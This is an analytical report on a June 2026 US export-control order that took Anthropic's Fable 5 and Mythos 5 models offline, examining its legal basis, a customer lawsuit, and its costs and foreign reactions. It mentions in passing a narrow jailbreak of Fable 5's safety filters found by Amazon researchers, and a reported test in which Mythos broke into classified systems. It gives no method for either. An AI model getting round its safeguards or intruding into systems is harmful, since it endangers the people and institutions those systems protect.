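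Anthropic's complaint that it had no details fairly describes the first call and the letter, but not the whole day. Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak. By Friday night, Anthropic had received what it called "verbal evidence" from the government and had read a report it believed had prompted the order. Amodei evidently knew enough during the calls to argue that the bypass was narrow.

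A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, and Anthropic told Axios that the approval was explicit. An earlier source on Anthropic's side had said only that the company gave notice several times and the government did not object. Nobody has produced a written approval.

Officials accuse Anthropic of failing to honour Trump's executive order of 2 June. Several sources told FOX Business that the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. The order set up a voluntary framework under which the government could examine a model for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 one week after Trump signed the order, before the review process was in place. The company could have waited, and officials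 may reasonably have resented that it didn't. But the charge is weak, because Anthropic could hardly have broken rules that were voluntary and unfinished. For the same reason, it is unclear what an "approval" would have meant.

Officials had already considered export controls during the SK Telecom dispute, which also somewhat weakens the claim that they were a last resort. The White House says it openly threatened Anthropic with them then, while Anthropic's side says it cut SK Telecom off without any such threat. Officials may still have preferred a voluntary withdrawal on Friday, but they had not exhausted the alternatives after four hours on the phone.

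Trump later described Amodei's conduct more favorably than his officials did. According to Quartz (2026), he told Axios that Amodei had responded to the directive "very quickly" and "very responsibly". Trump was describing the response to the letter, so his comments don't refute the officials' complaint about the hours before it. They do suggest that he did not think Amodei had defied him.

### Why everyone lost access

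The order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. In principle, American citizens in the country could still have used Fable 5 that night.

Anthropic had no effective way to verify which users were foreign nationals, since customers around the world send their requests to the same cloud service. It could have blocked connections from abroad, at least roughly, by checking where they came from. But that would have missed a French engineer in Texas, whose connection looks like any other American one. Business accounts were harder still, because an account belonging to an American firm may have dozens of foreign nationals using it.

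The order allowed no grace period, and no company could introduce citizenship checks for a worldwide service in an evening. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, according to Reuters, so a filter that let through even a small share of foreign users would have left Anthropic exposed to them. With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have built a system for checking passports or other proof of citizenship. Ma reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had said on X that demands for such proof were becoming more common across new technologies.

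The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Many of the company's staff were born abroad, and those who counted as foreign persons would have lost access to models they needed for their work. To keep the service up for Americans, Anthropic would have had to run it and monitor it for attacks without those employees.

These reasons apply most strongly to Fable 5, which was open to the public. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, so Anthropic knew who its customers were. It might in theory have kept a few of them connected by limiting access to teams made up entirely of US citizens, but it had only hours to act, and working out who was on each team would have taken days. Anthropic did not discuss this option in its statement.

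The government also appears to have wanted a complete shutdown. According to a reporter's post collected in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Amodei phoned Lutnick after reading the letter and told him, "This means we can't have the model out." Lutnick replied, "That's the point." A US official gave Axios the same account in different words. For an unrecorded conversation, this is unusually good evidence, because the official had little reason to invent it. It undercuts the idea that Anthropic overreacted to a narrower rule or switched everything off to embarrass the administration. It is also awkward for the government, which had used an export power to take a product away from Americans.

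The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so everything else Anthropic sold kept working. Anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

### Anthropic's objection to the recall

Anthropic published its response on Friday night. It said it would comply, apologised to customers, and called the order a misunderstanding that it hoped to clear up soon. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to come from a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said this order met none of those conditions.

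Much of the statement repeated what the company had argued at launch, that nobody can prevent every jailbreak, so the aim should be to make them difficult and catch the ones that succeed. By that argument, someone was bound to find a narrow bypass, and Amazon's report showed the system working roughly as planned.

The company's main argument was that if the government treated a narrow jailbreak as enough to recall a model, and applied that standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

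The factual premise is sound. Many specialists told Fortune that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that nobody knows a technical fix. If the standard were applied consistently, it would stop new releases and remove most of the models already on sale. The following weekend, officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could get past, which no company had ever built.

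As a prediction about the industry that summer, Anthropic's argument was exaggerated, because the government never said that any narrow jailbreak of any model was grounds for a recall. Officials said that only models at least as capable as Mythos were a threat, so the standard was closer to a jailbreak of a model at that level, and in June only Anthropic had such models. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the government was unlikely to extend the restriction to other companies.

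Anthropic could not easily object to officials holding such models to a special standard, either, because it had argued all spring that this class of model was different.

But the argument gets stronger over time. Developers release new frontier models because they are more capable than the old ones, so several companies would eventually reach the level of Mythos. An administration official told Axios that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration first. Once rivals caught up, every leading model would be powerful enough to worry the government and open to narrow jailbreaks. Unless officials distinguished minor jailbreaks from serious ones, they would have grounds to stop any of these models.

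Officials say they asked for a pause, and a pause while testers examine a report is much less drastic than a recall. Anthropic's statement did not really address this point. If every developer had to suspend a model for several days after a credible warning, releases would be slower and less predictable, but they would not stop. This would be a reasonable policy for a model that can break into computer networks. The way officials acted on 12 June is harder to defend. They gave 90 minutes' notice, offered no explanation on the first call, and stated no test that Anthropic could pass to end the pause.

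Officials disagreed about what would end the controls. Sacks said that the administration wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. However, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that an official said on the night of the order that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That fits the alarm over General Rudd's reported claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems during a test. Anthropic could train a better filter, but it could not control how quickly the government secured its systems.

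## What the Commerce Department's letter required, and whether the law allowed it

Lutnick imposed the controls "until further notice". No court has ruled on whether the law allowed them. Commerce had a reasonable case for controlling the models' weights, but a much weaker one for controlling ordinary use, because the department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export.

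### The terms of the letter

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Reuters and Bloomberg obtained copies, and Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter's central sentence, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. BIS approves such a license for a particular application. A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to someone new inside a foreign country. The requirement expressly included deemed exports and covered "any destination worldwide" and any foreign person "wherever located".

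The letter was broader than Anthropic's public summary, which mentioned only foreign nationals. It covered every destination, so it also applied to an American citizen using Fable 5 from a hotel in Paris. It may also have applied to the New York branch of a German bank, even if everyone working there was American, because organisations set up under foreign law count as foreign persons.

Lutnick set out how to apply for a licence and warned of criminal and civil penalties, but he gave almost no reasons. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The reports are compatible because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but offered no evidence of it. He did not say which military-intelligence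 uses the models would make possible. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that he also did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone to develop, produce or use.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about these gaps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical tests behind it. They also asked whether Commerce had measured other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested a reply by 26 June.

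### The power over emerging technology

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One comes from ECRA's provision on emerging technology, 50 U.S.C. § 4817 (reproduced by FindLaw). Congress required the executive branch to run a regular interagency process to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce must then control exports of those technologies, which it can do by publishing regulations or through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

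That phrase almost exactly describes an "is informed" letter and is the best support in the statute for what Lutnick did. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

However, the power extends only to technology that the process has already identified. In that process, officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. They must also allow public notice and comment. There is no public sign that they did any of this for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and they could hardly have done it in the three days between the launch and the letter. They might have started after Mythos Preview appeared in April, but then the public would have seen the request for comments.

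Congress put identification before control, so the more natural reading of the text seems to be that officials must collect comments before imposing even interim controls. Commerce could reply that interim controls are meant for urgent cases and would be of little use if officials had to collect comments first. This argument has some force, but interim controls would still cover the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a final regulation, which can take months.

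The four House members also asked about this process but cited the wrong paragraph. The notice-and-comment requirement is in § 4817(a)(2). They cited § 4817(b)(2)(B), which covers how strict a control should be and requires the Secretary to take into account existing lists of restricted countries and the technology's potential uses and users. That is a smaller problem for Lutnick, because a duty to "take into account" is easy to meet. Still, he imposed the same licence requirement on Canada as on Russia, so the country lists evidently made little difference.

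*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a choice between restricting a model only when it gives adversaries something they cannot get elsewhere and restricting any model with a sensitive ability, even if other available models have it too. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, takes the broader approach seriously because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But Congress required officials to consider foreign development and whether controls would work, so they would have had to weigh evidence like Anthropic's report that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could match the results of Amazon's tests.

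### The rule on foreign military intelligence

Lutnick's other authority was a BIS regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, titled *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It allows the bureau to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR, but only if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The regulation names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds two groups of heavily restricted countries. Its list of military intelligence bodies covers ten countries and includes Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau.

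A worldwide ban is hard to justify under a rule about so few countries. Commerce's partial answer is that the rule covers diversion, which often runs through other countries. A Chinese intelligence unit would probably not open an account in its own name. It could buy access through a front company in Singapore, and a licence requirement limited to China would not cover the sale. Mayer Brown, although sceptical of the order as a whole, accepted that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

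But the risk of diversion doesn't justify an order this broad. BIS can require a licence for "specific exports", and an order covering every export of a model to everyone doesn't fit that description. Commerce's earlier letters to chip companies had usually named suspect customers. Mayer Brown called it "without precedent" to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, because of the risk of diversion. Just Security also found the order's breadth new, though not the type of letter.

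The regulation's definition of a "military-intelligence end use" looks even more restrictive. It covers developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items, such as those on the US Munitions List, in support of a military intelligence body. Searching a power company's software for flaws would not obviously qualify. But Commerce probably did not have to show such a use, because the rule also appears to cover the risk that an item will reach a military intelligence body, whatever that body plans to do with it.

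The regulation also meant that Anthropic was unlikely to get a licence, even though Lutnick had invited it to apply. BIS reviews applications under § 744.22 with a "presumption of denial", so Anthropic would have had to persuade the bureau to make an exception. This is consistent with Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei that the purpose was to take the model off the market.

### Whether using a model is an export

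Both powers apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. In the X post *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, Phillips-Robins (2026) argued that Anthropic was not exporting anything and called the letter "legally deeply flawed".

Customers receive text from Fable 5, never its weights, design or source code. If a customer is abroad, only the text crosses the border.

BIS's *Export* (2016), § 734.13 of the EAR, defines exports to include an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* (2016), technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing.

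BIS adopted these definitions in June 2016, and its position then was that potential access to technology does not count as a release. The law firm Wiley explained in *Get Ready Here They Come* that an inspection must reveal the technology to count as one. The Harvard Law Review essay quotes BIS as saying that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. For example, a foreign visitor who walks past a machine on a factory floor has not received its design. Similarly, someone who chats with Fable 5 sees what the model can do but not how it works.

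The treatment of software supports this reading, at least inside the United States. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run but people can barely follow. The deemed export rule covers source code "but not object code". Engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but BIS still does not count handing over object code as a release. The Harvard essay argues that letting someone use a model should be treated the same way, even if a determined rival could learn to imitate the model from its answers. But the exclusion for object code appears only in the deemed export rule. Sending object code abroad can still be an export, so the comparison helps a visa holder in California more than a customer in Canada.

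BIS had also addressed remote use in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, these support the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Businesses have relied widely on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website more than two weeks after the letter. An agency may change its interpretation of a rule, and an advisory opinion carries less weight than a regulation, but Commerce gave no public explanation for abandoning a position it had held for 17 years.

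Congress has considered giving Commerce the missing power through the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to cover a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection, including the internet, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. BIS could then require a licence for such access, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. A similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), had two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. But the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

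Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill is good evidence of what legislators believed but weaker evidence of what the law means, because Congress sometimes legislates to clear up doubt about existing law, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot establish what both chambers meant in 2018. The bill would not have resolved the Fable 5 case by itself. It covers remote access to items under US export jurisdiction, so Commerce would still have had to show that the model was such an item.

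Other lawmakers took the same view of the law while the models were offline. On 26 June two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, arguing that export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips but do not adequately address renting them through the cloud (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). In November Commerce issued its own rule on China's remote access to advanced computing power, which *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses. Renting chips differs from querying a model, but in both cases the user benefits from an American product that never leaves its data centre.

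### The arguments for the order

Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter's text was public, considered the legal framework at least "facially plausible". He separated three things Commerce might have been controlling. The government's case is strongest for the weights, weaker for dangerous answers, and weakest for any use of the model at all.

The weights are the best fit. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of them could run Mythos 5 without Anthropic's account checks, so it would gain far more from them than from an ordinary account. However, a control on the weights alone would have left the public service running, because customers never receive them. It also does not match Lutnick's wording, which imposed the requirement on the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source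 code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so its drafters are very unlikely to have had chatbots in mind.

Commerce could instead have argued that some of the models' answers are technology. ECRA's definition covers information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the EAR's version uses "required" instead of "necessary". If the controlled item is software for carrying out cyberattacks, a detailed answer about how to build it might qualify. This argument avoids the problem with "release", because the user receives the answer. It is probably the most promising argument for controlling a model's output, and an order based on it could have been narrow.

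Lutnick's order, however, was broad. It did not specify particular answers or the controlled items they might help with, and most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with attacking computers. Rozenshtein explains that to justify blocking everything, Commerce would have to argue that the filters were too unreliable to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on whether Amazon's researchers had found a minor bypass or a serious failure, which is disputed. Even if the failure was serious, the dangerous answers would not exist until somebody asked for them. The order would therefore look like a control on potential access, and BIS had said that potential access is not a release.

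The argument about answers also applies differently to the two models. Users of Mythos 5 could get dangerous answers without a jailbreak, but Anthropic had vetted those users, which should have made diversion less likely. Diversion was easier with Fable 5, but its filters blocked most hacking requests. Commerce might have built a decent case against either model on its own facts, but Lutnick covered both in one letter with the same terms.

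One possible justification for controlling all access is the risk of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If enough access lets someone build a partial copy, Commerce could argue that access amounts to a slow release of the technology. Anthropic would have struggled to dismiss this risk, because it has complained about distillation by Chinese labs such as DeepSeek.

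The Harvard essay answers with the comparison to object code, from which a skilled engineer can also recover something valuable. That answer is good but incomplete, because Anthropic says foreign labs are already copying its models through distillation. A better objection is that distillation takes a great many questions, so a student in Madrid who asks for help with an essay gives nobody a copy of Fable 5. The danger would justify limits on bulk use or on particular customers much more easily than a ban on every foreign user. Fable 5 already had a classifier intended to stop distillation, and Commerce did not say publicly that the classifier had failed.

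### A developer, a visa holder and a researcher

Suppose a Canadian developer in Toronto has built an app that uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's API. The letter covered her both because Canada is a foreign destination and because she is a foreign person. On BIS's older interpretation, however, the model itself never went to Canada, and only text crossed the border. Anthropic might have needed a licence for an answer containing controlled technology, if sending that technology to Canada required one, but it would not have needed one for the rest of her work, such as debugging a payment page. Canada is also not one of the countries named in § 744.22, so Commerce would have had to rely on the risk that she, or someone using her account, would pass the access on.

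An Indian engineer who lives in San Francisco on a work visa and uses the ordinary Claude chat service is in a stronger position. Nothing leaves the country when he asks a question, so Commerce could restrict his access only through the deemed export rule. That rule applies only to releases of technology or source code, and he sees neither the model's code nor its weights. The Harvard essay concludes that, if his access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict it. His immigration status also matters, because the rule would no longer apply to him if he got a green card, as BIS's *Deemed Exports* confirms.

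The government's position is strongest for a British researcher on a temporary visa who works on Fable 5 at Anthropic's offices and can open the files that hold the weights. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and the law would treat her access as an export to Britain. No rule required a licence for the weights before 12 June, but an "is informed" letter can impose a licence requirement on an item that had none.

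Her lawyer could still argue that the weights are more like object code than source code, because they are long lists of numbers that a computer runs and people can barely interpret. If they count as object code, showing them to her in California is not a deemed export. Commerce would answer that the weights are the core of the technology, not just a program in machine-readable form. A court would have little to guide it, but Commerce's answer seems better, since someone trained to study the weights can learn a lot from them.

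Commerce soon gave up part of this stronger claim. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June. The department therefore restored access first to a group that included some of the people it had the strongest legal case for excluding.

### Other powers, published information and free speech

Commerce could have taken the more orthodox route of adding the models to its control list. The AI Diffusion Rule's category for model weights no longer existed, but Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have used 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified permanently. A public entry there, with technical thresholds, would have shown every developer which abilities worried the government. Unlike the letter, it would also have applied to Anthropic's competitors.

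The Treasury's sanctions powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) cover some transactions that export controls do not. US sanctions on Russia, for example, already cover certain cloud services. But the Harvard essay argues that this legal basis is even weaker. The executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology might have supported it, but that order was designed for imports. IEEPA's Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), also stops the government from using the Act to block "informational materials" such as books and films.

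The essay is only partly right that export control law lacks this limit. Under § 4817(b)(4), Commerce may not use its emerging-technology power over technology described in § 1702(b), the section that contains the Berman Amendment. If Fable 5 or its answers counted as informational materials, one of Lutnick's two grounds would fail. Commerce could still have relied on the military-intelligence rule, which has no such exception in its own text.

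The argument that the exception for informational materials applies is less convincing for a chatbot's answers than for a publisher's books. The Treasury's version of the exception protects material that already exists, and Fable 5 writes its answer after the customer asks. The argument is still far from absurd, because the answers are certainly information, and an explanation of photosynthesis from Fable 5 is hard to distinguish from the same explanation in a textbook.

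The EAR have their own exception, in § 734.7, for published software that is already widely available. The Harvard essay calls it "a plausible out" for Anthropic, since anyone could sign up for Fable 5. It would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the best argument against the order, which is that customers receive only answers and never the model. If that is right, Anthropic has not distributed the software to anyone, let alone published it. Its lawyers could offer a court the two arguments as alternatives, but a judge would notice that they conflict.

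Both exceptions reflect the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The outcome of a direct constitutional claim would have been harder to predict, because courts would first have to decide whether machine-written text is anybody's speech and whether users have a right to receive it. The claim would look strongest for a user asking about history or contract law and weakest for one asking for a working exploit. Hoefer notes that debates after the 1990s encryption lawsuits settled that the government can control intangible code. Arguing that a model is information would therefore not have been enough to defeat the order.

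### The Legion lawsuit and the limits on court review

The only known lawsuit against the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company, but its programmers included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion said the shutdown had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm because it could not win back ground lost to competitors. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary ruling to stop enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the case.

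Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also raised the informational-materials argument. Its claim of harm was easy to understand, but this kind of decision is difficult to challenge.

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for making regulations and allows courts to strike down arbitrary decisions. 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts almost everything Commerce does under ECRA from those parts of the Act. Legion therefore could not use the Act to argue that Commerce had too little evidence or should have consulted the public under the ordinary rules. The exemption leaves in place the separate comment period required by § 4817, but it makes a failure to hold one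 harder to challenge.

Courts can generally still hear claims that an official violated the Constitution or acted outside the powers Congress granted. Legion mainly made the second claim. But judges tend to grant relief on such claims only for clear violations, and they are usually reluctant to second-guess national security decisions. In a law review article on ECRA, Cremean (2026) also expects courts to uphold agency decisions on exports. Commerce could therefore have won even with the weaker reading of "export", if a judge found its reading debatable rather than clearly wrong.

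The EAR also allow anyone directly and adversely affected by a decision to file an administrative appeal, under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*. These appeals stay within the Commerce Department, whose head had signed the letter, so they offered little prospect of an independent review.

Legion dropped its suit after the government lifted the controls and access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Her firm's later analysis, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), notes that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Legion might have used that to argue that the dispute was not over. Because it withdrew, the court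 did not test Commerce's claim that using a model can be an export.

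## Costs and disputed motives while the models were offline

Legion's complaint is unusual because it describes harm to a named business. Most accounts of the shutdown's harm are predictions, and the available figures mostly cover Anthropic's overall finances or work that security teams had finished before 12 June.

### Customers

GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, suspended Fable 5 in all its products on the day of the order, according to the consultancy Centric DXB's *Three Days From Launch to Recall*. Copilot offers several models, so its users could switch to another.

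Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that the order had disabled a system "millions relied on" (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Millions may have tried Fable 5, but it had been on sale for only three days. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that nobody becomes dependent on a product that quickly, at least not enough to affect a large company's revenue. This seems right for most customers. A business that went back to Opus 4.8 on 13 June had roughly what it had been using on 8 June. Start-ups that had rebuilt their products around Fable 5 in launch week were worse off, but there were probably few of them.

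Worry about future shutdowns may have cost customers more than this one did. The law firm Steptoe advised companies not to let anything critical depend on a single model. A cautious firm would keep paying for a backup supplier even after Fable 5 came back. Steptoe added that the order, taken to its extreme, might require global firms to base staff access to tools on citizenship instead of role.

### Security teams

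The roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5, which could have helped them find software flaws. According to Krikorian, a single Firefox release had fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects.

These figures show what an earlier model achieved before the order, so they do not measure what defenders lost in June. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so members who still had that older model lost only the newer model's improvements.

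The projects had also patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws, or about 6%. Krikorian himself says the shortage is of people to sort through the reports and write repairs. A volunteer project with dozens of unread reports would hardly have noticed 18 days without new ones, but a bank with a large security team, or anyone using Mythos 5 to write the repairs, would have noticed much sooner.

Fable 5 mattered less to defenders than the protests suggested, because its filters blocked most requests to look for vulnerabilities. The open letter organised by Alex Stamos said the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", a complaint that fits Mythos 5 much better.

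Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, made a more modest argument to Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. He said that taking the models away from attackers also takes them away from defenders, and that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it patch the problem.

### Anthropic's foreign staff

The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American AI companies are foreign-born, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals shuts most of these companies' engineers out of their own flagship models.

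The rule did not apply to the many foreign-born engineers who are US citizens or hold green cards. The 70% figure is also the top of a range across several companies, not a count of Anthropic's employees. Fewer staff were restricted than that figure suggests, but they could still have included people Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak. The staff restriction for Mythos 5 lasted two weeks, until Lutnick exempted employees on 26 June. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this use of the deemed export rule "just absurd", according to Steptoe.

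### Revenue and the share listing

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year when it launched Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. At that rate, the company took in about $2.3 billion every 18 days. Anthropic kept selling everything except the two new models, so its direct loss was probably a small fraction of that sum.

No public figure narrows down the cost further. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to give investors before selling shares, describes the June controls and warns that similar actions could happen again. Reuters saw the prospectus, and its report, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026), gives no figure for lost sales. The prospectus warns of "material revenue losses" from the Pentagon's blacklisting in February, while for measures like the June controls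 it warns of "significant reputational harm".

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's growth slowed in that quarter, when its revenue was $17 billion. The timing does not fit the shutdown as the cause. The controls covered the last 18 days of the second quarter, in which Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. Its operating loss of $567 million came in the third quarter, after Fable 5 had returned, and the company attributed it to about $5 billion of short-term computing contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). New model prices and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). The shutdown could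 still have deterred some customers who would otherwise have signed up later, but these accounts do not isolate such an effect.

The threat to the share listing looked more serious in June. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public as early as the autumn. Semafor observed that it is hard to sell shares at such a price when a key product is off the market. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that Anthropic was hurting its future share price by fighting the government. He predicted the two sides would reconcile within 48 hours, but the government did not lift the controls until 30 June.

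During the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch published a pessimistic case in which Anthropic listed as late as April 2028 and was worth about $627 billion after 90 days of trading. Once the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch brought that date forward to 2027 and raised the valuation towards $720 billion. Its median valuation was about $1.1 trillion, and its median listing date moved from December to November 2026. These results come from one firm's model and suggest that the ban mainly widened the range of bad outcomes. Anthropic went public on 19 November and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

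Some analysts worried more about the rest of the industry. Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, wrote that the order was "not great news for U.S. tech firms" if it proved more than temporary, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). The government lifted the order two weeks later.

### The foreign case against depending on American models

European politicians saw the shutdown as proof that Europe relied too heavily on the United States. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* collects French reactions from almost every party. Far-right leader Jordan Bardella called for support for the French AI company Mistral. On the far left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament who had already gone to court to challenge Europe's data-sharing arrangement with Washington, called the order a clear case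 of a "kill switch". A European Commission spokesperson said more cautiously that the episode illustrated the need for technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to run essential technology without another country's permission.

Companies in Asia used the same argument to sell products. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Japanese AI company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use models they could run themselves.

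Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, argued that the order held a lesson for allied governments. An American official can cut off a hospital in Lyon in an evening without telling the French government, even if the hospital has a contract with Anthropic and pays its bills on time. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, drew the same lesson and called the order an "effective advertisement" for building AI elsewhere.

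Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, accepts that the dependence is real but rejects the claim that Washington used the order as a weapon against Europe. His main evidence is that Americans lost the models too. According to press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and they seemed content when that happened. He concludes that the order singled out foreigners because export control law does, and that officials had no other power they could use as quickly. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct what companies produce, but it is poorly suited to stopping a sale. No agency has the power over unsafe software that the Food and Drug Administration has over unsafe medicines.

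Christakis is very probably right about the intent, because Lutnick reportedly told Amodei that taking the model out of circulation was the point. An official who wanted to keep Fable 5 for Americans would have had little reason to be pleased with a complete shutdown.

But allies had reason to worry whatever the intent. The distinction between Americans and foreigners also began to matter once access returned. By the time the government lifted the controls, it had cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations, while Anthropic still had to arrange access for international Glasswing members, according to MLex (2026). A French power company, for example, could fairly complain that American organisations got access first, even if nobody meant to harm it.

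Christakis disagrees with fellow Europeans who said that Europe was better off without these models, arguing that European banks and hospitals need the best tools for finding flaws as much as American ones do. He also notes the irony that Europe has long argued that governments should step in when a powerful model's safeguards fail. He does not defend the 90-minute deadline or the failure to warn allies.

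He is equally critical of sorting users by nationality. On paper, the order left an American criminal free to use Fable 5 but excluded a British engineer protecting a water company. Christakis relays a similar complaint that a former US official made to the New York Times, that American policy at the time allowed some sales of advanced AI chips to China yet barred Canadians inside the United States from using a leading model.

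### Whether Chinese developers gained

Many critics said the order helped China. CEPA wrote that Chinese competitors were gaining ground but gave no figures. Graylin and Rosenwasser offered the most evidence.

On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and promoted it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the timing in arguing that both releases were responses to the order.

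The marketing may well have been a response to the order, but the models can't have been, because developers need weeks or months to train and prepare one, and the letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Saturday morning, Beijing time. Z.ai had almost certainly planned its release already. At most, the order gave it a good slogan and perhaps a reason to release sooner.

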